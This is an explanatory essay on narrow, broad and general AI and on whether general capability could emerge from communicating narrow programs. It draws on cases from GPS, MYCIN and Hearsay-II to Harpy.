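# Narrow and general AI, and the prediction that broad AI would emerge from communicating narrow systems

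## What narrow and general AI mean, and what the prediction claimed

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or one limited field, such as playing chess or planning delivery routes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including tasks it wasn't built or trained for. Broad AI lies between the two and is competent in many fields, but doesn't necessarily match people in all of them. AI researchers have drawn some form of this distinction since the 1950s, though the labels came decades later.

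From the 1980s on, some people predicted that general AI would emerge from narrow AI. Specialised programs would exchange knowledge and requests, each making up for what the others lacked, until the network as a whole was broadly capable. Versions of the prediction range from the mildest, which is close to a truism, to the boldest, in which intelligence appears without anyone having built it in.

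### Breadth, skill and adaptation

Someone who calls a system "general" may mean that it does many things, that it does them well, or that it can handle things it has not encountered before. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates the first two. It defines performance as how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen standard. The performance scale runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", which means better than everybody.

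A system can rate high on performance or generality without rating high on the other. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, has the top performance rating but is narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, counted as general but had only an "emerging" performance rating, even though it could write short essays about as well as a typical skilled adult.

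Dividing AI into just narrow and general is crude, though. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in levels, and only the top level covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure such systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were objecting to the two-way split in the Morris scheme. Broad AI would fall somewhere below the top level.

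Adaptation is harder to see from outside. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill is poor evidence of it, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. He gave the example of a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a sample of situations in a video game, then uses the action for whichever stored situation is nearest. With a dense enough sample, the table could play to any standard, but it would be no help with a different game. His real-world example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It had only ever handled 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well short of champion level found strategies that beat it reliably.

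Chollet grades adaptation as well. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation handles surprises across one wide field of activity, such as driving or housework, including surprises that the builders could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. (His "broad" concerns surprises within a field; "broad AI" concerns the number of fields. A system could be competent in fifty fields and adapt badly in every one.)

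Even people are general only by human standards. Given a small set of points on a map, they easily find a nearly shortest tour through all of them. Chollet notes that when asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the same point about the term "human-level", arguing that there is no canonical set of tasks, and no agreed way to add up abilities, against which to measure it. Any claim that a system is general therefore depends on a choice of tasks, even if that choice is unstated.

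In 1980, the philosopher John Searle drew a separate distinction between strong and weak AI, which concerns whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind or is only a tool for studying minds. A system could do everything a person can do without settling that question. Morris and colleagues set it aside because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine.

### The three claims

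In a network of n programs, let Sᵢ be the set of tasks that program i can do on its own to some agreed standard.

The coverage claim is that the network does every task that some member can do:

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

It is hard to dispute that a network of narrow programs can do every task that any one of them can do, since this takes only a list of the programs and a rule for choosing among them. The network gains breadth, but it is no more skilled or adaptable than before, because each task still goes to one program working alone. Chollet makes a related criticism of AI tests that combine many tasks. If the developers know the tasks in advance, the test still measures skill, however many tasks it includes.

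The composition claim is that cooperating programs can also solve problems that none of them can solve alone. Suppose one program's output can serve as another's input, over as many steps as necessary, and let K be the set of tasks the network can then do. K contains the whole union and, if the programs fit together at all, further tasks. It should include only tasks that the network can do through chains it can form as built. Otherwise the claim is too broad, because a collection of logic gates would count as able to do everything a computer can, even though each gate performs one trivial operation and engineers supply the wiring.

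An economic model gives a feel for how large the gain from composition can be. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, imagine coders with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, a kind of average that the weaker skill drags down. A coder working alone therefore scores

2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

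and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, and its competence is 5. Nobody has learned anything, and competence has nearly tripled. The three call this "mosaic intelligence". The numbers are invented for illustration, so they show that the effect is coherent and leave open how big it is in practice. The model also has a ceiling: a team's average skill at coding can never exceed that of its best coder, so combining people yields no skill that every one of them lacks.

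The emergence claim is that a large enough network becomes generally intelligent without anyone designing it to be. G is the set of tasks that a generally intelligent system must be able to do, including ones it has never encountered. If the programs are fixed, G contains tasks outside K, because people decided what each program accepts and returns before those tasks came up. The programs would therefore have to do more than pass outputs along. They might, for instance, learn from their interactions, so that the sets Sᵢ grow.

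Current versions of the idea rely on an analogy with human organisations. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call their version "patchwork AGI" and point to corporations and research institutes, which take on problems too broad for any one person. This is good evidence that a group can do what no member could do alone, but weaker evidence that general intelligence can emerge from narrow parts, since the employees were already generally intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes collectives that might have abilities "far superior to the mere sum of their parts", but their members are already AGIs, so neither analogy covers narrow programs combining into a general one.

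The words "large enough" also need care. Imas and colleagues model coordination as an ability separate from competence. With the coordination score they give to coders and writers, output per worker peaks at a firm of six, so twelve coders produce more as two firms of six (59.5 units) than as one firm of twelve (57.2). Output per worker keeps rising with every added member only if the score passes a threshold, and they leave it as an empirical question whether AI systems will pass it. The model measures output and doesn't directly measure generality, but it undercuts the assumption that adding members must make the whole more capable.

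### A network of three programs

A weather program might accept a place and a range of dates and return a forecast for each day. A route program might accept a start, a destination and a list of roads to avoid on each date, and return the shortest remaining route for each date, with its length. A price program might accept a list of dated journeys, work out the cost of fuel and tolls, and return the journeys in order of total cost.

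The weather program can answer "Will it snow on the pass on Tuesday?" on its own, so coverage requires only sending the question to that program.

Suppose a florist wants to know the cheapest day next week to send a van across the mountains without driving it through snow. The weather program forecasts snow on the pass from Monday to Wednesday. The route program is told to avoid the pass on those days, so it returns the valley road, which is 320 kilometres long. For the rest of the week it returns the pass road, which is 200 kilometres long. The price program ranks Thursday and Friday as cheapest, because the toll on the pass goes up at the weekend. The answer depends on all three programs. Without the forecast, the van would set out over the pass on Monday. Without the route program, there would be no distances to price, and without the price program, there would be no reason to prefer Thursday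 to Sunday. The task therefore belongs to K but to none of the three sets Sᵢ.

On Thursday morning the driver calls to say that protesting farmers have blocked the pass road with tractors but are letting some vehicles through. He asks whether to wait, turn back or try to talk his way past. None of the programs accepts a message about a protest or returns advice on dealing with farmers, so no chain of them can produce an answer. A dispatcher who had never dealt with a blockade would still work out what to do, so this task is in G but outside K.

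Someone could write a fourth program, S₄, for blockades. Adding it to the union would make K grow, perhaps by a good deal. But the programmer would have done the adapting, by noticing the gap and filling it, and the network would be as unable to handle the next surprise as it was the last. Chollet argues that when an engineer writes a single program to pass a single test, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The same argument applies to a network whose programs were all written that way.

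A defender of emergence could reasonably reply that few surprises are entirely new. A blockade, for example, combines a closed road, a negotiation and a deadline, and a network of ten thousand programs might well contain one for each. If nearly every surprise is like this, K is so close to G that the difference hardly matters. But the reply works only if something in the network can take the driver's phone call and break the problem into those parts. That step looks a lot like the general ability whose origin the claim was meant to explain.

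How much this matters depends partly on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, one of nine formulations that Morris and colleagues review, defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A vast collection of programs could in principle meet that standard through K alone. So could a network that passes the test of Tomašev and colleagues, which is to routinely solve tasks beyond any single member, across enough cognitive domains. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's formulation, also among the nine, requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, which no collection of fixed programs can do, whatever its size.

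In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the machine with one well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out the pooled expertise of all such adults, which is where a network of specialists would do best. They give equal weight to ten abilities, from general knowledge to speed. GPT-5, a broad system, scored 57 per cent in 2025 and zero for storing new long-term memories. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that the definitions from Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet measure three different quantities. This seems right, and it means that two people could agree on what a network does and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

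### What any such network needs

The florist example left out what had to happen between the programs. Any such network has four requirements, whatever its members are made of, and we will use them to compare the designs of each period.

It needs a way to find the right program. A fixed table is enough for three programs, but when there are ten thousand, some written by strangers and some out of date, finding the one that forecasts snow on mountain roads is a separate problem.

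Communicating programs also need a shared meaning for their messages. If the weather program returns "snow: 3", the 3 could mean centimetres on the ground, hours of snowfall or a grade on a warning scale, and the van's route depends on which. The builders have to agree on the units, which is the easy part, and also on whether "the pass" means the summit or the whole road and how much snow closes it.

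Tasks also have to be split up. The florist asked one question, and someone or something turned it into three, put them in a workable order (prices last, because they depend on the distances) and returned a single answer. Tomašev and colleagues give this job to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and combines the results. They look to standard communication protocols to let agents discover one another's skills.

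Finally, the network needs a way to settle conflicts, for example if a second weather program forecasts clear skies for Monday. Averaging the two forecasts would not settle whether to close the road. The network could instead trust the program with the better record, take a vote among several, or refer the matter to a person. Present-day teams of language models also have this problem. The failures that Imas and colleagues list for them include conflicts between agents, faulty checking of results, and context lost when one agent hands work to the next.

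Coverage requires only the first of these, a way to find the right program. Composition requires all four, although a designer who knows the tasks in advance can work them out by hand, as with the florist's van. Emergence requires much more, because the network would have to find, interpret, divide and arbitrate in situations that nobody anticipated when setting up the arrangements.

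## From general problem solvers to expert systems, 1956–1984

The founders of AI research hoped to write one program that could work on almost any problem, rather than a network of specialised ones. Most of them turned to specialised programs only after general ones had disappointed them. The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which the mathematician John McCarthy helped to organise. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon attended, and the following year they built the General Problem Solver (GPS) with the programmer Cliff Shaw.

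### The General Problem Solver

They meant the name fairly literally. GPS had a procedure for solving problems but no information about any particular problem. According to *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a summary from the University of Texas, the program needed a description of the possible states, the start and the goal, and a set of operators, which are actions that change one state into another. It also needed a way to identify differences between states and a table linking each difference to the operators likely to reduce it.

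GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up an operator that should reduce it. If the rules don't yet allow that operator, GPS sets a subgoal of reaching a state where they do and runs the same procedure on that subgoal. Newell and Simon called this means–ends analysis.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, is a good small example. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose a small disc sits on a large one on the left peg, and both must move to the right peg.

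1. GPS finds that both discs are in the wrong place. It deals with the large disc first, because the user has ranked that difference as more important, and selects the operator "move the large disc to the right peg".
2. The small disc is on top of the large one, so the move is illegal. GPS sets the subgoal of clearing the way.
3. The right peg has to stay free for the large disc, so GPS moves the small disc to the middle peg. It then goes back to the postponed move and puts the large disc on the right peg.
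4. GPS compares again and finds one remaining difference, the position of the small disc. It moves the small disc to the right peg and stops.

With three discs the subgoals have subgoals of their own and the solution takes seven moves, but the procedure is the same.

The ranking in step 1 keeps GPS from wasting moves. If GPS had started with the small disc, it would have put that disc on the right peg at once, then had to take it off again to make room for the large one. In this example the user, rather than GPS, works out that large discs should come first and writes that into the description.

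George Ernst and Newell reported the widest trial of the program in their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They tried it on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, symbolic integration, proofs in logic and the parsing of simple sentences. Each task needed its own handwritten description. The river puzzle's description had to specify who was on each bank, where the boat was and which crossings were legal. Integration needed a way of writing expressions and a list of standard integrals, and parsing needed a grammar. Someone also had to decide which differences the program should look for and in what order.

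The trial demonstrated a kind of generality, since one procedure worked on all eleven tasks and GPS didn't need a separate program for each. But the tasks were small, and whoever described them had already done a good part of the thinking.

### Power and generality

In an article on ill-structured problems, also published in 1969, Newell proposed a reason why such a program would struggle. He argued that methods tend to lose power as they gain generality. A method can use only the information it requires about a problem, so a method that requires very little applies to many problems but has little information to help solve any of them.

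Looking up a name in a directory shows the trade-off. Reading the entries one by one works for any list, but takes about half a million looks on average in a list of a million names. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name and repeating takes at most twenty looks, but works only if the list is in alphabetical order.

Newell treated all problem-solving methods as improvements on a single basic one, which is to generate possible solutions and test each of them. A later paper, *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, argues that many of these improvements move part of the test into the generator, which then never produces the candidates that the test would have rejected. For example, someone trying to open a four-digit lock who knows that every digit is even can try 625 codes instead of 10,000. This saving comes entirely from knowing something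 about the code. The paper derives several standard search methods largely in this way, although some of the derivations need other changes too.

Savings like this matter because of how fast a search grows. If there are n possible moves at each step and a solution takes r steps, the number of sequences to consider is

nʳ

With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10¹⁰ sequences of ten steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would get through them in just under three hours. There are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, which would take the same computer about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster would get only thirteen steps deep in three hours, instead of ten. Advice that eliminates seven of the ten moves at every step helps much more, because it leaves 3²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, or about 3.5 billion, which the original computer can check in an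 hour.

AI researchers call this sort of advice a heuristic, a rule of thumb that cuts down the search without guaranteeing a solution. Good heuristics usually depend on the subject. For example, advice about which chess moves to ignore doesn't help solve integrals.

Newell's trade-off applies to individual methods. It doesn't rule out a system that has many powerful methods and some way of choosing among them, which is roughly what people later hoped to get from a network of specialists. Newell himself kept pursuing generality. *Allen Newell* (1997), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, describes his decades of work to overcome the inflexibility of GPS and his other early programs, in pursuit of a general theory of the mind.

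### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, AI programs were falling short of what researchers had promised, and this was becoming a problem for their funders. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with several replies in a collection usually known as the Lighthill report (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

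Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect the two, which he labelled "building robots" and which included most research on general problem solving. He thought that programs across the field worked only when their programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. He wrote that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the growth shown in the calculation above.

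Chess was one of Lighthill's main examples. The best programs of the time played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. They chose moves with a formula for scoring positions that people had built from their own knowledge of the game, so he credited the intelligence to those people and only the speed to the computer. Chollet made much the same argument about skill nearly fifty years later.

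Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, was an awkward case for Lighthill. He admired it and knew that it had revived some researchers' optimism. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to sustain a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject.

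Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics because of it. He thought it didn't matter that people supplied the heuristics, since finding out how a program can use such knowledge was a legitimate scientific aim. Nobody could yet say how much heuristics would help with very large stores of knowledge. He conceded that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics.

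McCarthy's response, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, was sharper, though he conceded more about GPS. He agreed that some people had been too optimistic about general methods. He listed GPS among the schemes that were supposed to handle any problem once given the relevant knowledge, and noted that its inventors' belief in it had led to published predictions that failed. He still expected someone to eventually find a general scheme that worked. He thought Lighthill had missed the main difficulty, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all.

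Lighthill had also pointed to an automatic landing system, built with conventional engineering, that landed large aircraft more reliably than pilots did. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip was a different problem, he argued, because the aircraft would first have to tell the strip from a road, and there might be cows or potholes on it. This difference seems to deserve more attention than either man gave it, because the landing system's reliability depended on other people preventing unexpected conditions.

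Lighthill's report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. His critics had a good case that he undervalued basic research, but they didn't really contradict him on how the general programs that existed in 1972 performed.

### DENDRAL and MYCIN

Lighthill praised DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues had begun at Stanford in 1965. It worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Given those measurements and the chemical formula, DENDRAL listed possible structures, with the most plausible first.

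A molecular formula alone leaves far too many possible structures. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules, and twenty carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. These are among the simplest compounds, with no rings and no other elements. DENDRAL's builders used what chemists knew about how molecules break apart to rule out most candidates. Lighthill attributed the program's success to this careful study of detail.

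DENDRAL's builders gave up the breadth sought in GPS and concentrated on knowledge of one field. Such programs came to be called expert systems. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis.

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as rules, each with a condition and a conclusion. A rule in the same style might read:

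> IF the patient has meningitis, and
> the headaches or other neurological symptoms began at least a week before admission to hospital,
> THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis.

The wording and the number are made up, but the clue is one that MYCIN's developers mention. The 0.4 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the condition supports the conclusion, and it isn't a probability. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combines them as

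a + b(1 − a)

A second rule with a strength of 0.3 would therefore raise the total to 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. More evidence always increases the total but never takes it past 1.

MYCIN reached a diagnosis by finding rules with relevant conclusions and checking their conditions. If it lacked a fact, it looked for other rules that could establish it or asked the doctor. The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had asked a question, and see the rule behind it. This reasoning method was not specific to medicine, and the developers later offered it separately as EMYCIN, to which other people could add rules for other fields. MYCIN therefore contained a general program, but that program could not solve problems until someone added knowledge of a particular field.

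### Testing MYCIN against doctors

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the assessors knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a better test of the program's advice on meningitis.

A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student read summaries of the cases and prescribed treatment. They could consult any books they liked and had no time limit. The team ran MYCIN on the same summaries, and added the treatment each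 patient had actually received.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer program. Each specialist first decided on their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

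| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
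| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN was also fairly sparing with drugs. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable cause, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The judges' main complaint about MYCIN was that it prescribed too few drugs in the three cases where it failed to win a majority. It had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted two drugs.

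The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. It led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers weren't all equally good, but the gap between the student and everyone else could account for much of that difference. Yu and colleagues recognised that ten cases was a small number. They measured whether experts approved of the prescriptions, and left the effect on patients in a working hospital for later studies.

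The researchers suggested several reasons for MYCIN's success, including that its rules covered meningitis more fully than most doctors' knowledge did and that it checked them systematically. Five of the seven missed infections in the table came from one case of tuberculous meningitis. Doctors can fail to think of a rare disease like this, but a program checks for it every time once someone has written the rules.

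### McCarthy's objection

MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy (1983) asked specialists whether doctors should have it on their own computers, and reported their answers in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. Some worried about keeping it up to date. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease after the program was finished, and a doctor who typed in the name of a new bacterium saw only "unrecognized response". Others thought MYCIN was unsafe outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its abilities.

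McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. Rejecting an unfamiliar bacterium is less dangerous than a failure the doctor may not notice. His example of an unnoticed failure was cholera. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died first of fluid loss from diarrhoea.

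A missing rule about fluids is only part of the explanation. McCarthy noted that MYCIN's ontology, the set of things it could hold information about, included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It barely included patients. MYCIN asked many questions about the patient being treated but had no way to compare one patient with another, which would have made it difficult to modify the program to learn from experience.

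MYCIN also didn't predict what a treatment would do. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a recommendation, because the specialists who supplied the rules had already thought about the consequences. A doctor couldn't ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin. The cholera case is harder still, because the drug kills the bacteria at the same time as the patient loses fluid. McCarthy considered representing simultaneous events a major unsolved problem for all of AI.

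He also doubted that more rules of the same kind would be enough. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they hear. A MYCIN-style rule ties a fact to one procedure, so each new use may need another rule.

McCarthy thought some programs, such as those that play chess, could be useful without common sense. He was unsure whether MYCIN needed it, because a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. MYCIN's high score in the evaluation also depended partly on human understanding, because the program accepted only single words and standard phrases, and a person had to turn each case summary into answers it could use.

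Researchers had already begun to join specialised modules through shared memory, in what they called blackboard systems, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to write down common sense. A program that dealt with dehydration could have recommended fluids, and together with MYCIN it might have saved the cholera patient. But MYCIN had no concept of fluid loss, and therefore no basis for consulting another program about it. McCarthy thought that an advanced version might need to work out that a certain Dr Smith would know about cholera because he specialised in tropical medicine. A program in a network would need the same kind of knowledge about the other programs, and it would first have to detect that it needed one of them.

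## Early designs for cooperating programs, 1959–1986

A program doesn't have to identify which other programs could use its results if someone has already arranged for those results to reach them. Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed an early arrangement of this kind in *Pandemonium* (1959). The paper described a recogniser, made of simple parts he called demons, for patterns that nobody could fully specify in advance.

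Each demon at the bottom checks a printed letter for one feature, such as a vertical stroke or a closed loop, and "shouts" louder the more clearly the feature is present. Above these, each letter of the alphabet has its own demon, which multiplies each shout by a weight for how much that feature counts towards its letter, then adds up the results. A final demon picks the letter with the highest total. Suppose a smudged P produces shouts of 1 for a vertical stroke, 0.7 for a loop and 0.5 for a pair of horizontal strokes. If the P demon gives the vertical stroke and the loop a weight of 1 each, its total is 1.7. If the F demon gives the vertical and horizontal strokes a weight of 1 each and the loop a weight of −1, its total is 0.8, so the final demon picks P. The system learns by adjusting the weights and replacing features that contribute little.

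Selfridge favored the design partly because he thought a collection of "quasi-independent modules" would be easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. Later designers made the same argument. Selfridge limited his claims for the design, saying he wasn't proposing a machine that could learn to type just from hearing speech.

Of the four things that any network needs, Pandemonium mainly provides a way to settle conflicts, by comparing totals. The designer has fixed which demon reports to which, so the system doesn't have to find programs or divide up tasks. Every message is a single number, so it hardly needs a shared language. This design is enough because the system only ever answers one question.

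### The Hearsay-II blackboard

Between 1973 and 1976, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, which answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. Understanding speech takes several kinds of knowledge at once. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "brings" from "rings", has four possible versions of "tell Bob rings" and may need grammar and context to choose between them. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe dividing this knowledge among separate programs, called knowledge sources, which never call one another directly.

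The knowledge sources communicate through the blackboard, a shared memory of hypotheses about what the speaker said. The blackboard has seven levels: sound measurements, segments, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases, and the final query to the database. Each hypothesis has a label (such as the word "flying"), a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound can stay on the blackboard together.

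Every knowledge source has a condition that triggers it and an action that it then performs.

| Knowledge source | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| SEG | A new recording | Divides the sound into labelled segments |
| POM | New segments | Proposes types of syllable |
| MOW | New syllables | Proposes words |
| WORD-SEQ | New words | Proposes short sequences of words |
| PARSE | A new sequence | Makes it a phrase if the grammar allows it |
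| PREDICT | A new phrase | Lists words that could come just before or after it |
| VERIFY | A list of predicted words | Checks each word against the sound |
| CONCAT | A verified word | Adds it to the phrase |
| RPOL | Any new or changed hypothesis | Rates its credibility |
| STOP | A complete sentence, or a stalled search | Discards weak rivals, or ends the search |
| SEMANT | An accepted sentence | Turns it into a database query |

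Two more knowledge sources control how many words and sequences the others propose, and raise the number if the search stalls.

One change to the blackboard can trigger far more work than the computer has time for. A scheduler therefore gives each waiting action a priority and runs the highest-priority action first. The priority depends on how credible the triggering hypotheses are, how much of the recording they cover, and what the action is likely to add.

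Erman and colleagues trace the system's work on the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The numbers in brackets are credibility ratings.

1. SEG, POM and MOW work upwards from the sound and put 90 words on the blackboard. "Are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" are correct. The other 86 are wrong, and "any" and "Feigenbaum" are missing.
2. WORD-SEQ checks which words can be neighbours and produces four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85), and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). PARSE accepts all four as grammatical.
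3. PREDICT lists 292 words that could follow "are", and VERIFY rejects 277 of them. "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's builders, gets a higher rating (85) than the correct word, "any" (65).
4. Neither word rates highly enough to pursue at once, so the scheduler switches to the other end of the sentence. PREDICT lists 100 words that could come before "and Feldman". VERIFY keeps 24, with "Feigenbaum" (80) ahead of "Weizenbaum" (70). The scheduler also tries to extend "eight", and drops it.
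5. "Feigenbaum" has a lower rating than "Reddy" but covers much more of the recording, so the scheduler continues from there. "By" (80) fits in front of it better than "about" (75), and "any" fits in front of "by".
6. As CONCAT adds "any", it detects that the same word also ends the phrase "are any". It joins the two phrases into a complete sentence (85).
7. STOP discards several dozen rivals that could no longer win. The scheduler pursues a few that still might, and gets as far as "are Reddy cited by". When nothing better appears, STOP accepts the sentence, and SEMANT turns it into an instruction to keep only articles by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

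No knowledge source could have done this alone, because MOW missed two of the six words and the grammar contains no information about the sound. "Feigenbaum" was added to the blackboard through predictions from the end of the sentence, and "any" through predictions from the beginning. This clearly fits the composition claim, although the builders had designed every knowledge source for this one task.

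The scheduler improved the results considerably. When the team removed the priorities and ran every triggered action in turn, the word-for-word error rate rose from 29 to 48 per cent, and processing took more than twice as long. At the lower levels, though, using the scheduler to prioritize promising hypotheses made performance worse. MOW ranked the correct word between fourth and fifth on average, among about twenty wrong ones, so the top-rated word was often wrong. The team eventually ran the lower levels in a fixed order and used the scheduler only after WORD-SEQ had formed sequences, whose ratings were more reliable.

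Hearsay-II deals with the problem of finding the right program by having each knowledge source specify what triggers it. Someone writing a new knowledge source doesn't need to know which programs write the hypotheses it reads or which programs read the ones it writes. This made it fairly easy to replace parts. The first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 per cent of sentences wrong with a 250-word vocabulary. By September the team had a substantially different set of knowledge sources that worked well with 1,011 words. This improvement is decent evidence for Selfridge's argument about modules.

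The team supplied both the shared meaning and the division of the task by choosing the levels and the permitted labels before the system processed any speech. Other researchers reused the framework to interpret images and the structure of protein crystals, but they had to supply levels and knowledge sources for each subject. In this respect the framework was like EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without its medical rules.

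The language Hearsay-II understood was also narrow. In a test on 34 sentences, it misunderstood two with a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, four with 1,011 words and a similarly tight grammar, and seven with 250 words and a looser grammar. Loosening the grammar seems to have caused more errors than quadrupling the vocabulary did, though the numbers are small.

### Harpy and the case for one network

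Hearsay-II was part of a five-year programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 1971. The programme aimed to produce a system that had a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstood fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Carnegie-Mellon also built Harpy for the programme. Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy combined the best features of two earlier systems: Hearsay-I, which had cooperating modules, and Dragon, which represented everything in one network.

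Harpy used much the same kinds of knowledge as Hearsay-II, but a compiler merged most of it before the system processed any speech. The compiler turned the grammar into a network of words in which each path was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the network where words meet. The final network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

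To recognise a sentence, Harpy works through the recording from left to right, looking for the path through its network that best matches the sound. At each step it keeps only the paths whose scores are close to the best, a method called beam search, so it keeps fewer when one path is well ahead. It typically has to match about 3 per cent of the network.

Erman and colleagues reproduce the results from September 1976, when the programme ended. Both systems used the same vocabulary and grammar, and the same program for dividing sound into segments.

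| | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 |
| Speakers | 5 | 1 |
| Sentences misunderstood | 5% | 9% |
| Computing (million instructions per second of speech) | 28 | 85 |

The difference in accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because Hearsay-II got two of 22 sentences wrong (nine per cent) and would have matched Harpy with one mistake fewer. But Reddy reports an error rate of 16 per cent for Hearsay-II on about a hundred sentences with the same grammar, even though those sentences came from the material the team had used to develop it. Harpy was probably more accurate, and it was certainly faster, since Reddy puts Hearsay-II at between 2 and 20 times slower.

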